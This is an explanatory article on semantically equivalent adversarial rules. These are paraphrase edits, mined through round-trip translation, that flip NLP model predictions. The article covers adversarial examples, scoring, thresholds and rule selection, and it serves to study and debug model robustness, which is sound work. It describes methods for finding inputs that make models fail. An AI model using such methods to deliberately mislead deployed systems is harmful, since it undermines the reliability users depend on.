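# Semantically equivalent adversarial rules mined from round-trip translation

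## What does it mean for a model to fail on a reworded sentence?

Semantically equivalent adversarial rules are search-and-replace edits, such as "What is" → "What's", that preserve a sentence's meaning but change the output of a natural language processing (NLP) model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed them in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* as a way to find bugs in systems that answer questions or judge the tone of film reviews. Their program rewords a sentence by translating it into French and Portuguese and back into English, keeps the wordings that change the system's output, and generalises those edits into rules that a person can read and check. The idea comes from work on image recognition.

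### Small changes to images

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label, such as "panda". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from an image x that a network labelled correctly, picked a different label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r.

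The "smallest" change r is the one that puts the least distance between the two pictures, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences in their pixel values. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, the search turned assorted photographs into "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. People can't see a change of that size. Random noise does much less damage. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. On adversarial digits, with a distortion about one-sixteenth as strong, the networks they attacked got none right.

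Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, limited how much each pixel could change. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to differences that small. Yet altering each pixel by .007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of that encoding, was enough to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave a picture. The alteration is so small that no human judge is needed to confirm that the label should have stayed the same. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the phenomenon as a very small distance between two inputs that look identical to the eye.

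### Why sentences are harder

The smallest edit to a sentence replaces, adds or removes a whole character or word, and readers notice it, unlike a change of 1/255 in a pixel's brightness. The number of edits is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while adding another word may make no difference to the task. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "this was a good movie", where changing "good" to "bad" is one substitution and should change any competent classifier's answer.

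In language, the counterpart of invisible noise in an image is a paraphrase, a different wording that says the same thing. Jia and Liang (2017) made this comparison in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, a year before the 2018 paper, but did not attack models with paraphrases because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and reliable paraphrases were hard to generate. They used edits that alter the meaning instead, and the rest of the subject depends on the distinction they drew between the two kinds of edit.

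### Oversensitivity and its opposite

Oversensitivity is a model's tendency to change its prediction when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The image classifiers above show the visual form of this fault. Jia and Liang called the opposite fault overstability, where the meaning changes but the prediction does not. They illustrate it with two similar sentences that state different facts, one about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and one about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. An overly stable model treats the two as the same.

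To test for overstability, they used *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Their program took a question, replaced its nouns and adjectives with antonyms and its names and numbers with similar ones, invented a false answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and false answer into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and the statement was added to the end of the paragraph. In one example, the question asks about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph supports the answer John Elway. After a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean and a "Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, a model that had answered correctly changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

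Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. That is a worst-case figure, since the program tried up to five added sentences per question and kept the most damaging one. When the program instead added one sentence picked at random, which is a fairer comparison with people, human readers lost 3.4 points, while the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely lost between about 30 and 34. Retraining one model on paragraphs with such sentences added raised its score on the original attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But it scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the set of false answers, apparently because it had learned to skip the last sentence.

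These reading models date from 2016 and 2017, so the size of the drop should not be taken as a current figure. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tested a later type of reading model on naturally occurring edits to the passage, such as copy-editing and vandalism, and the largest drop it found was 3.06%. That test is easier, though, because nobody chose the edits to make the model fail.

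A single model can be both overstable and oversensitive. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied a network that answers questions about pictures. It correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building are, but it also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks are and how fast they were speaking. When the researchers replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet" or "childhood", 75.6% of the previously correct answers did not change, which is overstability. The same network was also oversensitive, since putting the empty phrase "in not many words" in front of every question cut its accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%. Mudrakarta and colleagues trace the behaviour to the network's reliance on generic words like "how", "many" and "what", which would explain why changing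 the content words had little effect and adding filler had a large one.

Overstable models also seem to ignore edits rather than fail because the edits are unfamiliar. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) examined model errors on passages where an edit, such as inserting "almost", should have changed the answer. In 82% of these errors, the model gave the answer that was correct before the edit.

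*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList, a method that tests for the two faults separately. One kind of test uses edits that should leave the prediction unchanged, and another uses edits that should push it in a known direction. In tests of Google's commercial sentiment service on tweets about airlines, switching place names, which has no bearing on sentiment, changed the prediction 20.8% of the time. Adding a rude remark such as "You are lame" made the score noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time. Both kinds of test are necessary, since a classifier that called every tweet positive would pass all the tests of the first kind. The 2018 rules detect only oversensitivity, so a model that handles them correctly may still ignore much of each sentence.

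### The question about teacher misconduct

Ribeiro and colleagues open with a passage saying that several high-profile cases in the United States had brought increased scrutiny of teacher misconduct. Asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", the model correctly answers "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When "What has been" is contracted to "What's been", the model instead answers "teacher misconduct", which is false because the publicity did not result in misconduct.

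The failure would look fairly mild on the usual overlap score. The new answer contains two of the five correct words and nothing else, so its F1 is about 0.57. Ribeiro and colleagues simply count it as a changed prediction, which is more sensible for a reader who wants to know what the publicity led to.

Corrupting a single character, as in "What haL been the result of this publicity?", produces the same wrong answer. This kind of corruption comes from HotFlip, in which Ebrahimi and colleagues found character changes that mislead a news classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues object that it makes the question nonsensical, which is a little strong, since people can mostly still read the text. When Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers sort news items into topics, the workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on corrupted ones, though a news item offers more context than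 an eight-word question. The better objection is that hardly anyone writes "What haL been" except by accident or to break something, whereas people often write "What's been", so a fault triggered by the contraction will turn up in ordinary use.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words. To protect the meaning, they required the two words to share a part of speech and to be close in a numerical representation of word meaning, and they did not allow swaps of very common words such as articles and auxiliaries. Under those conditions they could build only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right. The ban on common words also rules out edits like "What has" → "What's", which change only common words.

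### The definition

Ribeiro and colleagues call a paraphrase that changes the model's prediction a semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA. Write f for the model, x for the original sentence and x′ for the altered one. Then

$$\mathrm{SEA}(x, x') = \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{SemEq}(x, x') \wedge f(x) \neq f(x')\right]$$

SemEq(x, x′) is 1 if the two sentences mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. The wedge means "and", so the whole expression is 1 only when both conditions hold. "What's been the result of this publicity?" scores 1. The "haL" version scores 0, if one accepts that the corruption spoils the question. Replacing "result" with "cause" also scores 0 whatever the model answers, because it changes the question and the correct answer may change too.

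The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a paraphrase that turned a wrong prediction into a right one would also count as a SEA, and would also be evidence that the model is unstable. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues kept only sentences that the model had originally got right, so every adversary they report causes a mistake.

SemEq is the difficult part of the definition. Image research could use distance to judge whether two inputs were equivalent, but here the formula assumes that someone can say whether two sentences are. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, a write-up of a reading-group discussion of the paper, reports the objection that linguistics has no precise and objective definition of meaning, and that two sentences can have the same effect in a particular task without being synonymous. In the place-name test,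 for example, changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet about an airline preserves its sentiment but changes its meaning. The 2018 paper aims for the stricter standard, sameness of meaning, and makes it computable with a score from translation models. It calls two sentences equivalent when the score clears a threshold set with the help of crowd workers' judgements.

### Black-box access

The formula needs only the model's outputs f(x) and f(x′), so it works on a black-box model, meaning one we can query for predictions without using anything inside it. HotFlip needs white-box access because it uses the gradient, which is calculated from the model's internal parameters and estimates how much each possible character change would increase the error. HotFlip can rank all the changes with a single backward pass through the network.

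Without the gradient, the search is trial and error, as Nie points out. The program generates paraphrases of x, queries the model on them, and stops when the prediction changes or when the remaining candidates no longer count as equivalent. This is less efficient than using the gradient, but it works on any model that accepts text, including a commercial service whose training data and design are undisclosed. Even if none of the generated paraphrases changes the prediction, another wording still might.

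### Why held-out accuracy misses these faults

The standard way to evaluate a model is to hold out part of the data before training and measure accuracy on that part. The held-out part comes from the same source as the rest. To build SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowd workers write 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, using the same web interface and instructions. They then randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to development and 10% to testing. The test questions therefore share the writing habits of the training questions, even though they are about different articles. If the crowd workers seldom used contractions, a model could handle contractions badly and lose almost no accuracy on the test.

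A second gap would remain even with better sampling, because accuracy is measured on only one wording of each question. It therefore doesn't distinguish a model that can answer a question however it is phrased from one that can answer it only in the crowd worker's wording. Goodfellow and colleagues had made a similar complaint about image models, comparing them to a Potemkin village that holds up on ordinary data and falls apart elsewhere. The comparison fits language models less well in one respect, because they can also fail on ordinary data, such as a contraction that wasn't in the sample.

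### The three tasks

Ribeiro and colleagues looked for such faults in models for three tasks. In machine comprehension, the model answers a question about a paragraph with a stretch of that paragraph, as in the example about teacher misconduct. In visual question answering, it receives a photograph and a question beginning with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how", and chooses among four answers. The questions come from the collection that Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) assembled in *Visual7W*. In sentiment analysis, the model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative.

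## How does translating a sentence out and back yield scored paraphrases?

Ribeiro and colleagues use machine translation both to reword sentences and to score the results. The underlying idea is about a decade older than neural translation.

### Pivoting through another language

In *Paraphrasing with Bilingual Parallel Corpora*, Bannard and Callison-Burch (2005) wanted to collect English paraphrases from existing text. Earlier researchers had compared several English translations of the same French novel, but few such sets exist. Text that pairs each sentence with its translation is much more common. The European Parliament's proceedings alone supplied about a million matched German and English sentences.

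The method rests on the assumption that two English phrases probably mean the same thing if they translate to the same foreign phrase. In one sentence from the proceedings, costs are "under control", and in another, someone wants to keep costs "in check". The German version of both sentences has "unter kontrolle", so "in check" becomes a candidate paraphrase of "under control". The German phrase is called the pivot, and German is the pivot language.

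A phrase usually has several translations, and each of those can lead back to several English phrases. Bannard and Callison-Burch rank the candidates by adding up all the routes:

$$p(e_2 \mid e_1) = \sum_f p(f \mid e_1)\, p(e_2 \mid f)$$

Here e₁ is the original phrase, e₂ is the candidate, and f runs over the foreign phrases. The probabilities come from counts. For example, p(e₂ | f) is the share of f's occurrences that line up with e₂ in the English text.

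The assumption does not always hold. Bannard and Callison-Burch put the top-ranked paraphrases of 46 phrases into real sentences and asked two English speakers whether each sentence kept its meaning and stayed grammatical. The pass rate was 74.9% when people had corrected the matching of German and English phrases by hand, but 48.9% when the matching was automatic. Many of the failures were grammatical, since the method picks a phrase without looking at the sentence around it. For example, "curb" could replace "under control" and produce "This situation is curb in terms of security". Other failures came from phrases with more than one sense. "At work" led to both "at the workplace" and "operate" through different German phrases, and the sum mixes the two senses. Adding French, Spanish and Italian text raised the pass rate from 48.9% to 55%.

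### Whole sentences and many pivots

*Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation* (Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata, 2017) replaced the phrase counts with neural networks. In such a translation network, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation one word at a time. At each step the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence and the words it has already written. Because the network works with the whole sentence, it is less likely to produce something like "is curb". It also learns which word sequences are normal English, so garbled sentences tend to get low probabilities.

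The simplest neural round trip translates an English sentence E₁ into one French sentence F, then translates F back. The trouble is that the second network receives only F:

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, F) = P(E_2 \mid F)$$

The second network cannot recover anything that F leaves out. Portuguese, for instance, commonly uses "dedo" for both fingers and toes, so if "What is on her toe?" is translated with "dedo", it may well come back as a question about her finger. A single bad translation causes the same kind of error.

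Mallinson and colleagues therefore keep the K most probable translations, F₁ to F_K, and run a decoder on each of them in parallel. At every output position they combine the decoders' probabilities for each word w:

$$P(y_t = w \mid y_{<t}, F_1, \dots, F_K) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(F_i \mid E_1)\, P(y_t = w \mid y_{<t}, F_i)$$

The symbol y_t is the word at position t, and y_{<t} is the sequence of words before it. The program weights each decoder's prediction by P(F_i | E₁), the probability the first network gave to translation F_i, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two French translations of "Good movie!" have weights 0.8 and 0.2. If the first decoder gives "Good" a probability of 0.8 as the opening word and the second gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. After choosing a word, the program feeds it to all the decoders,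 so they continue the same English sentence.

With two or more pivot languages, the program does this for each language and averages the results. French can help with the toe example because it has a separate word for toe, "orteil". Multiplying the averaged probabilities of all the words gives the probability of the whole paraphrase, P(E₂ | E₁). The same calculation works for a sentence that someone else wrote, so the system can score paraphrases as well as generate them.

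Mallinson and colleagues tested whether these probabilities agree with human judgment, using 26,455 pairs of English phrases, each rated by five people for similarity of meaning on a five-point scale. They measured the rank correlation between the probabilities and the ratings, which is 1 when both put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Pivoting through German and Czech gave a correlation of 0.53. An earlier study had reported 0.41 for the phrase-based method, which descends from Bannard and Callison-Burch's counts.

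Most of the improvement came from using many pivot sentences. With a single pivot, the neural method scored between 0.29 and 0.34, below the phrase-based figure. With up to 200 pivots, French alone reached 0.46 and Czech alone 0.52, so the second language added fairly little. The correlation of 0.53 is only indirect evidence about full questions, because the rated items were single words and short phrases.

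Crowd workers also compared paraphrases of full sentences. For each of 300 sentences, they ranked three paraphrases by meaning and fluency: one from the neural system, one from a phrase-based system and one by a person. The neural paraphrases had the best average rank, 1.83, against 2.00 for the human ones and 2.26 for the phrase-based ones. The human paraphrases were a weak benchmark, though, because two of their three sources were noisy and contained typos and ungrammatical sentences.

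### The 2018 translation models

Ribeiro and colleagues use translation both to generate paraphrases and to score them. They decided against scoring with embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, because embedding scores don't explicitly penalise unnatural sentences and because generating new sentences from embeddings requires extra context or another model.

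They trained translation models in both directions between English and Portuguese, on 2 million sentence pairs, and between English and French, on 1 million. The text came from the European Parliament's proceedings, news and other sources, and they used the default settings of OpenNMT-py, an open-source translation toolkit. These training sets were small even for the time; Mallinson and colleagues had trained their French models on 39 million pairs. Mallinson and colleagues also did not test Portuguese, so the correlation of 0.53 comes from a different system trained on more data.

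The program generates candidates with beam search. At each step, it extends each partial sentence by one word and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable results. This produces a list of probable complete sentences without trying every combination of words.

The program then tries these candidates on the model, from the highest semantic score down to the threshold τ. For example, when asked "What color is the tray?" about a photograph, the model correctly answers "pink". The closest paraphrase, "What colour is the tray?", changes the answer to "green", and a search for a single adversary can stop there. To mine rules, the program keeps every adversary above the threshold, including "Which color is the tray?" and "What color is it?". "How color is tray?" is further down the list and also changes the answer, but it is useless as evidence of a bug because it is ungrammatical.

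### Why divide by the probability of the original?

The raw probability P(x′ | x) is a poor measure of paraphrase quality. The probabilities of all the sentences the system could produce from x must add up to 1, so if x has many good paraphrases, each of them gets a low probability.

Nie writes this out with an unnormalised score φ(x′ | x), the system's score for a paraphrase before it is forced into a probability. Let Π_x be the set of paraphrases that the system can generate from x, including x itself. Then

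$$P(x' \mid x) = \frac{\phi(x' \mid x)}{\sum_{i \in \Pi_x} \phi(i \mid x)}$$

The denominator depends on x and on how many good wordings surround it. It is the same for every paraphrase of x, though, and also for x itself, so dividing one probability by the other cancels it:

$$\frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)} = \frac{\phi(x' \mid x)}{\phi(x \mid x)}$$

P(x | x) is the probability that the round trip returns the original sentence unchanged. The semantic score of Ribeiro and colleagues is this ratio, capped at 1:

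$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose a paraphrase and its original sentence both have a raw probability of 0.1. Their ratio, S, is 1, meaning the system rates the two wordings as equally good. If a paraphrase of another sentence has a raw probability of 0.2 and that sentence itself gets 0.5, S is 0.4. The second paraphrase has twice the raw probability of the first but a lower score.

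The cap matters when the original is oddly worded. A smoother paraphrase can then be far more probable than the original. The ratio could be 5 or 50, and the cap treats all such cases as fully equivalent.

The slides Ribeiro and colleagues used to present the work give a small example with the sentence "Good movie!". Its figures look like rounded numbers chosen for illustration rather than measurements. The last column divides each probability by 0.35.

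| Output of the round trip | Probability | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| Good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| Good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Great movie | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Movie good | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Another slide gives the same calculation for the single word "good", where the round trip returns "good" with probability 0.7 and "great" with 0.2. The raw probability of changing "good" to "great" is therefore 0.2 here and 0.1 in the other example. Dividing by the probability of getting the original back gives 0.29 in both cases, which is desirable because the substitution is the same.

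Mallinson and colleagues had already used a related correction, but they compared P(E₂ | E₁) with P(E₂ | E₂), the probability that translating the *paraphrase* out and back returns it unchanged. They did this because a sentence full of rare words gets a low probability whatever it paraphrases. The 2018 score divides by a quantity that depends only on the original, so it does not offset rare words in the paraphrase. This may be part of why the scorer favours common words.

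### Setting the threshold

Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ for S to 0.0008. They generated candidate adversaries, asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each one meant the same as its original, and chose the τ that split these judgements with the lowest entropy.

Entropy here measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of the pairs in a group are equivalent according to the workers, the entropy is

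$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

which is 0 when all the pairs in the group have the same verdict and 1 when the verdicts are evenly divided. Any threshold splits the pairs into those above it and those below it. Imagine 100 judged pairs, half of them equivalent. One threshold puts 60 pairs above the line, 45 of them equivalent, and leaves 5 equivalent pairs among the 40 below. The two groups have entropies of 0.81 and 0.54, and the average weighted by group size is about 0.70. A looser threshold puts 80 pairs above the line, 48 of them equivalent, and its average is about 0.87. The first threshold sorts the pairs more cleanly, so it wins.

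This procedure finds the best available threshold, which may still separate the pairs poorly. In the invented example, a quarter of the pairs above the winning threshold are not equivalent. Minimising entropy also treats the two kinds of mistake alike, although they have different consequences for debugging. Accepting a false paraphrase can make a correct change of answer look like a bug, while rejecting a true one only means one fewer bug on the list. The paper reports the value of τ but not how many pairs the workers judged or how cleanly τ separated them.

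The threshold is very permissive. A paraphrase passes if it is at least 1/1,250 as probable as the original sentence. If the slide's figures are taken at face value, "Movie good" scores about 0.003, more than three times the minimum. The threshold therefore removes the worst candidates but lets through plenty of bad English, so a person has to check what remains.

One reason the threshold τ is so low is that a sentence's probability is a product of word probabilities. If a rewording makes each of ten words half as probable, S is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.00098, which just passes. With an eleventh such word, it fails. The formula doesn't adjust for length, whereas Mallinson and colleagues did so before comparing their probabilities with human ratings. A thorough rewording of a long sentence is therefore more likely to fail a fixed τ than a clumsy change to one word.

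The threshold, τ = 0.0008, also depends on the translation models that produced the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues released those models with their code, *sears*, which runs on their own copy of OpenNMT-py and 2017 versions of other software. Anyone who uses a newer translation system would have to collect judgements and set τ again, because its scores would be on a different scale.

### What a round trip does to a sentence

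Translation models tend to preserve sentence structure. For example, a person reworded "Where is the blue van?" as "What is the blue van's location?", a change that Ribeiro and colleagues' method did not find. A round trip often replaces only a word or two, as when Mallinson and colleagues' system turned "a beverage that starts with the letter p" into "a drink that begins with the letter p". In concurrent work, Iyyer and colleagues (2018) trained a paraphrase network to produce different sentence structures. Preserving structure is partly an advantage for finding rules, since a short local edit is easier to turn into a search-and-replace rule than a rebuilt sentence.

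Round trips also favour common words. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, used this bias to measure how unusual a text's phrasing is. They translated chatbot replies, coding sessions and essays into Japanese and back, assuming that the meaning would stay the same while common phrasing replaced unusual phrasing. For nearly all of the recent large models, the original text contained more rare word combinations than its round-trip version. For the older and smaller Llama models, whose wording is more ordinary, the round trip made little difference to this measure. This suggests that a round trip has a modest effect on a plain question such as "What color is the tray?" and mostly loses rare or idiomatic wordings.

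Clark and colleagues chose Japanese because, according to earlier research, pivot languages unrelated to English yield more varied paraphrases. French and Portuguese, the pivots used in 2018, are closely related to each other and share many words with English, so they probably kept the paraphrases close to the original wording.

The 2018 scorer also handles function words poorly. It doesn't penalise a changed preposition enough, and people later rejected some of the rules that resulted.

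Round-trip translation works worst on long texts. In one of Mallinson and colleagues' own examples, a news sentence about sandstorms from Inner Mongolia, it turned "60% of the land is desert" into "60% of the desert is desert". Ribeiro and colleagues call the existing models inaccurate for long texts and restrict their method to sentences. In the reading task, they therefore reword the question but not the paragraph.

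### Round trips against paraphrases by language models

Today the obvious alternative to round-trip translation is to ask a large language model for a paraphrase. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, compared the two methods on Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. They translated the comments into ten languages and back with several translation systems, and separately prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to paraphrase them.

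Round-trip paraphrases stayed closer to the original than directly prompted ones. On an embedding-based similarity scale with a maximum of 1, round trips averaged 0.87 through the commercial translator DeepL and 0.85 through GPT-4, while the prompted paraphrases averaged between 0.68 and 0.70. But the round trips also changed fewer words. Of all the distinct words in an original and its new version, about 50% appeared in only one of the two for DeepL, against 81% or more for the prompted paraphrases. Embedding similarity tends to be high for texts that share words, so part of DeepL's lead may reflect its smaller changes in wording. Ribeiro and colleagues had rejected this kind of score because it does not penalise unnatural sentences.

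The quality of the translator mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Round trips with MarianMT, a family of freely available translation models, scored only 0.48 on average. Round trips with GPT-4-turbo scored 0.15, and their outputs averaged 21 words, compared with 13 for the originals. A score as low as 0.15 looks more like the result of a fault in the experiment than of poor translation.

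Radliński and colleagues also added the new comments to the training data of two small classifiers and measured F1 on the five rarest emotions. For one classifier, DeepL's round trips raised the score from 0.17 to 0.39, while the best prompted paraphrases reached 0.31, which was no better than adding five plain copies of each comment. For the other classifier, GPT-3.5's paraphrases reached 0.39 and DeepL's round trips 0.38.

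In an earlier comparison, *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) found that about 80% of the round-trip texts were duplicates. They also checked a tenth of their generated texts by hand, on six datasets covering sentiment, news topics and user requests. They judged 98% to 99% of the round-trip texts to be valid paraphrases that kept the original's label, compared with 100% of the paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Duplicates limit a search for adversaries more than the occasional invalid sentence does, because testing a model on a duplicate shows nothing new. Ribeiro and colleagues' beam search avoids exact repeats within one list, but it can't create variety that the translation models don't have.

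Prompted language models are therefore a better source of varied wordings than round trips, which are more conservative. The 2018 method also has to score sentences that no paraphraser generated, because it must judge what a rule does to thousands of other sentences. The translation models can compute P(x′ | x) for any pair of sentences, but a chatbot that returns only text would need a separate scorer.

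## How does one edit that flips a prediction become a general rewrite rule?

A developer learns from one adversary only that the model fails on one wording of one question. A search over a whole dataset can produce many adversaries, but Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that people have the patience to read many of them or would generalise well from the ones they did read. Their program instead generalises the adversaries into search-and-replace rules and cuts these down to a short list for a person to check.

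A rule has the form r = (a → c), where a is the pattern to look for and c is the replacement. The sentence produced by applying r to x is written r(x). If r is movie → film, then r("Great movie!") is "Great film!". The program rewrites only the first match in a sentence, so color → colour would turn "What color is the cat and what color is the dog?" into a question with both spellings. A sentence without the pattern stays the same.

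The program takes the model, a set X of sentences that the model gets right, and a budget B, the number of rules a person is willing to read. It collects the adversaries for every sentence in X and derives candidate rules from each one.

### Proposing rules from an adversary

Suppose a model answers "What color is it?" correctly but changes its answer for "Which color is it?". The program looks for the shortest unbroken run of words that must be replaced to turn one question into the other. Only the first word differs, so the edit is What → Which.

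The rule What → Which is very broad because it rewrites every question that contains "What", so the program also proposes narrower versions that include the word before the edit, the word after it, or both. Nothing comes before "What" here, so the only additional rule is What color → Which color. This rule rightly doesn't change "What is he doing?", but it also doesn't change "What shape is it?", where the same edit would work just as well.

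Part-of-speech tags allow rules of intermediate generality. The program uses spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, to give every word a coarse tag, such as NOUN, and a finer one, such as WP for wh-pronouns ("what", "who") or VBZ for third-person singular present-tense verbs ("is", "has"). Each word in the pattern can then appear as itself or as either of its tags. In the running example, this produces What NOUN → Which NOUN, WP color → Which color and WP NOUN → Which NOUN, among others.

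A tag may also appear in the replacement if the pattern contains the same tag, and it then stands for the word matched in the pattern. For example, What NOUN → Which NOUN turns "What shape is it?" into "Which shape is it?" Nie's list of candidates includes What color → WP color, which looks like a slip, since the pattern has no tag to determine which word replaces WP.

Each word can take three forms, so the pattern "What" has three versions and "What color" has nine. This one adversary can therefore yield up to 12 candidate rules. An edit to one word in the middle of a sentence has four possible contexts (no neighbour, the word before, the word after, or both) and can yield up to 3 + 9 + 9 + 27 = 48 candidates.

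Many of these candidates are bad rules, sometimes because of their tags. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mined the rule What VBZ → What's from their reading model. It works for "What is" and "What has", but "makes" is also a VBZ, so the rule would turn "What makes the sky blue?" into "What's the sky blue?".

### Filtering rules with the translation scorer

The program keeps a rule only if its outputs usually mean the same as the sentences they came from:

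$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{SemEq}(x, r(x))\right] \geq 1 - \delta$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over sentences. SemEq is 1 or 0 for each sentence, so this average is the share of outputs that meet the threshold τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so at least 90% of the outputs must meet it.

Ribeiro and colleagues give What → Which as an example of a rule that fails. It works in "What color is it?" but turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". Their slides add "What is the person looking at?" and "What was I thinking?", where the rule fails in the same way. "Which" normally needs a noun after it in questions like these, and a pattern consisting only of "What" puts no condition on the next word.

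Suppose 200 questions contain "What", and a noun follows it in 80 of them. If the swap works only before a noun, What → Which has a pass rate of at most 40%, and the program discards it. What NOUN → Which NOUN matches only the 80. If 76 of its outputs pass, its rate is 95%, and the program keeps the rule even though it also produces four poor questions such as "Which time is it?".

The translation models score the output of every rule without human review, so any error in their scoring carries over into the filter. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, reports one such error. In one of their attacks on systems that check claims against Wikipedia, they swapped nouns and adjectives for related words and passed the claims through the 2018 translation models. Some of the results were nonsensical yet had an extremely high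 probability relative to the original, typically when they repeated many words. Thorne and colleagues therefore discarded the highest-scoring quarter of the claims as well as the lowest. The 2018 score is capped, so it would count such a sentence as a perfect paraphrase. This error probably matters less for rules, which change only a few words and seldom add repetition.

The 10% allowance can also cause problems because bad outputs that the scorer misses will tend to be concentrated among the apparent adversaries. An edit that changes a question's meaning is more likely to change the model's answer than one that preserves it, since the correct answer may have changed too. A rule that preserves meaning in 95% of the sentences it rewrites could do so in a much smaller share of the sentences where the prediction changes.

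### Which sentences does the average cover?

Ribeiro and colleagues write that a rule should have a high probability of producing equivalent sentences "when applied", which suggests averaging over only the sentences the rule changes. But their formula doesn't include that condition, and Nie reads it as an average over the whole corpus.

The two readings can disagree about whether a rule passes the filter. A sentence that the rule leaves unchanged is identical to itself, so it has a semantic score of 1 and counts as a success. Suppose a rule's pattern occurs in 30 out of 1,000 sentences and the rule produces a bad paraphrase of all 30. Its pass rate is 0% averaged over the sentences it changes but 97% averaged over the whole corpus, which is enough to pass the filter. If the average is taken over the corpus, any rule that matches fewer than a tenth of the sentences would pass, however bad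 its outputs were.

Only the narrower average, taken over the changed sentences, therefore makes the filter useful for uncommon patterns, and it is probably what Ribeiro and colleagues intended. The code would show what the program computes, but the README of *sears* covers only installation. Anyone who reimplements the method should use the narrower average and say so.

### Choosing a short list

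Even after filtering, the pool can hold far more rules than a person will read. One way to shorten it is to give every rule a value of its own:

$$\sum_{x \in X} S(x, r(x))\,\mathrm{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

Each adversary adds its semantic score S to the total, and every other sentence adds nothing.

Weighting by S matters because the threshold is so low. An adversary that only just clears it adds almost nothing to a rule's value. A rule that changes 100 predictions with an average score of 0.01 has a value of 1, so it ranks below a rule that changes two predictions with scores of 0.6, which has a value of 1.2. The ranking therefore favours natural wordings much more strongly than the filter does, and the rule that causes the most mistakes may not come first.

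Ranking rules by these values would fill the list with near-duplicates. Every question that What color → Which color turns into an adversary is also one that What NOUN → Which NOUN turns into an adversary, with exactly the same output. A person who has read the broader rule learns nothing from the narrower one. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore assign a value to the whole set of rules R:

$$\max_{R,\ |R| \leq B}\ \sum_{x \in X}\ \max_{r \in R}\ S(x, r(x))\,\mathrm{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

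The paper's formula has |R| < B, but its text allows up to B rules. Because of the inner maximum, each sentence counts only once, at the best score that any rule in the set achieves on it. This is a weighted coverage problem, where a rule covers a sentence if it turns that sentence into an adversary, and the weight is the semantic score.

This example has four sentences, a budget of two rules, and invented scores. Sentences x₁ and x₂ begin with "What is", while x₃ and x₄ contain "color".

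| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Rule's own sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is → What's | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| What is → So what is | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| color → colour | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Ranking the rules by their individual sums selects the contraction and the "So what" rule. Both cover the same two sentences, so the pair's value is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, the same as the contraction's value alone.

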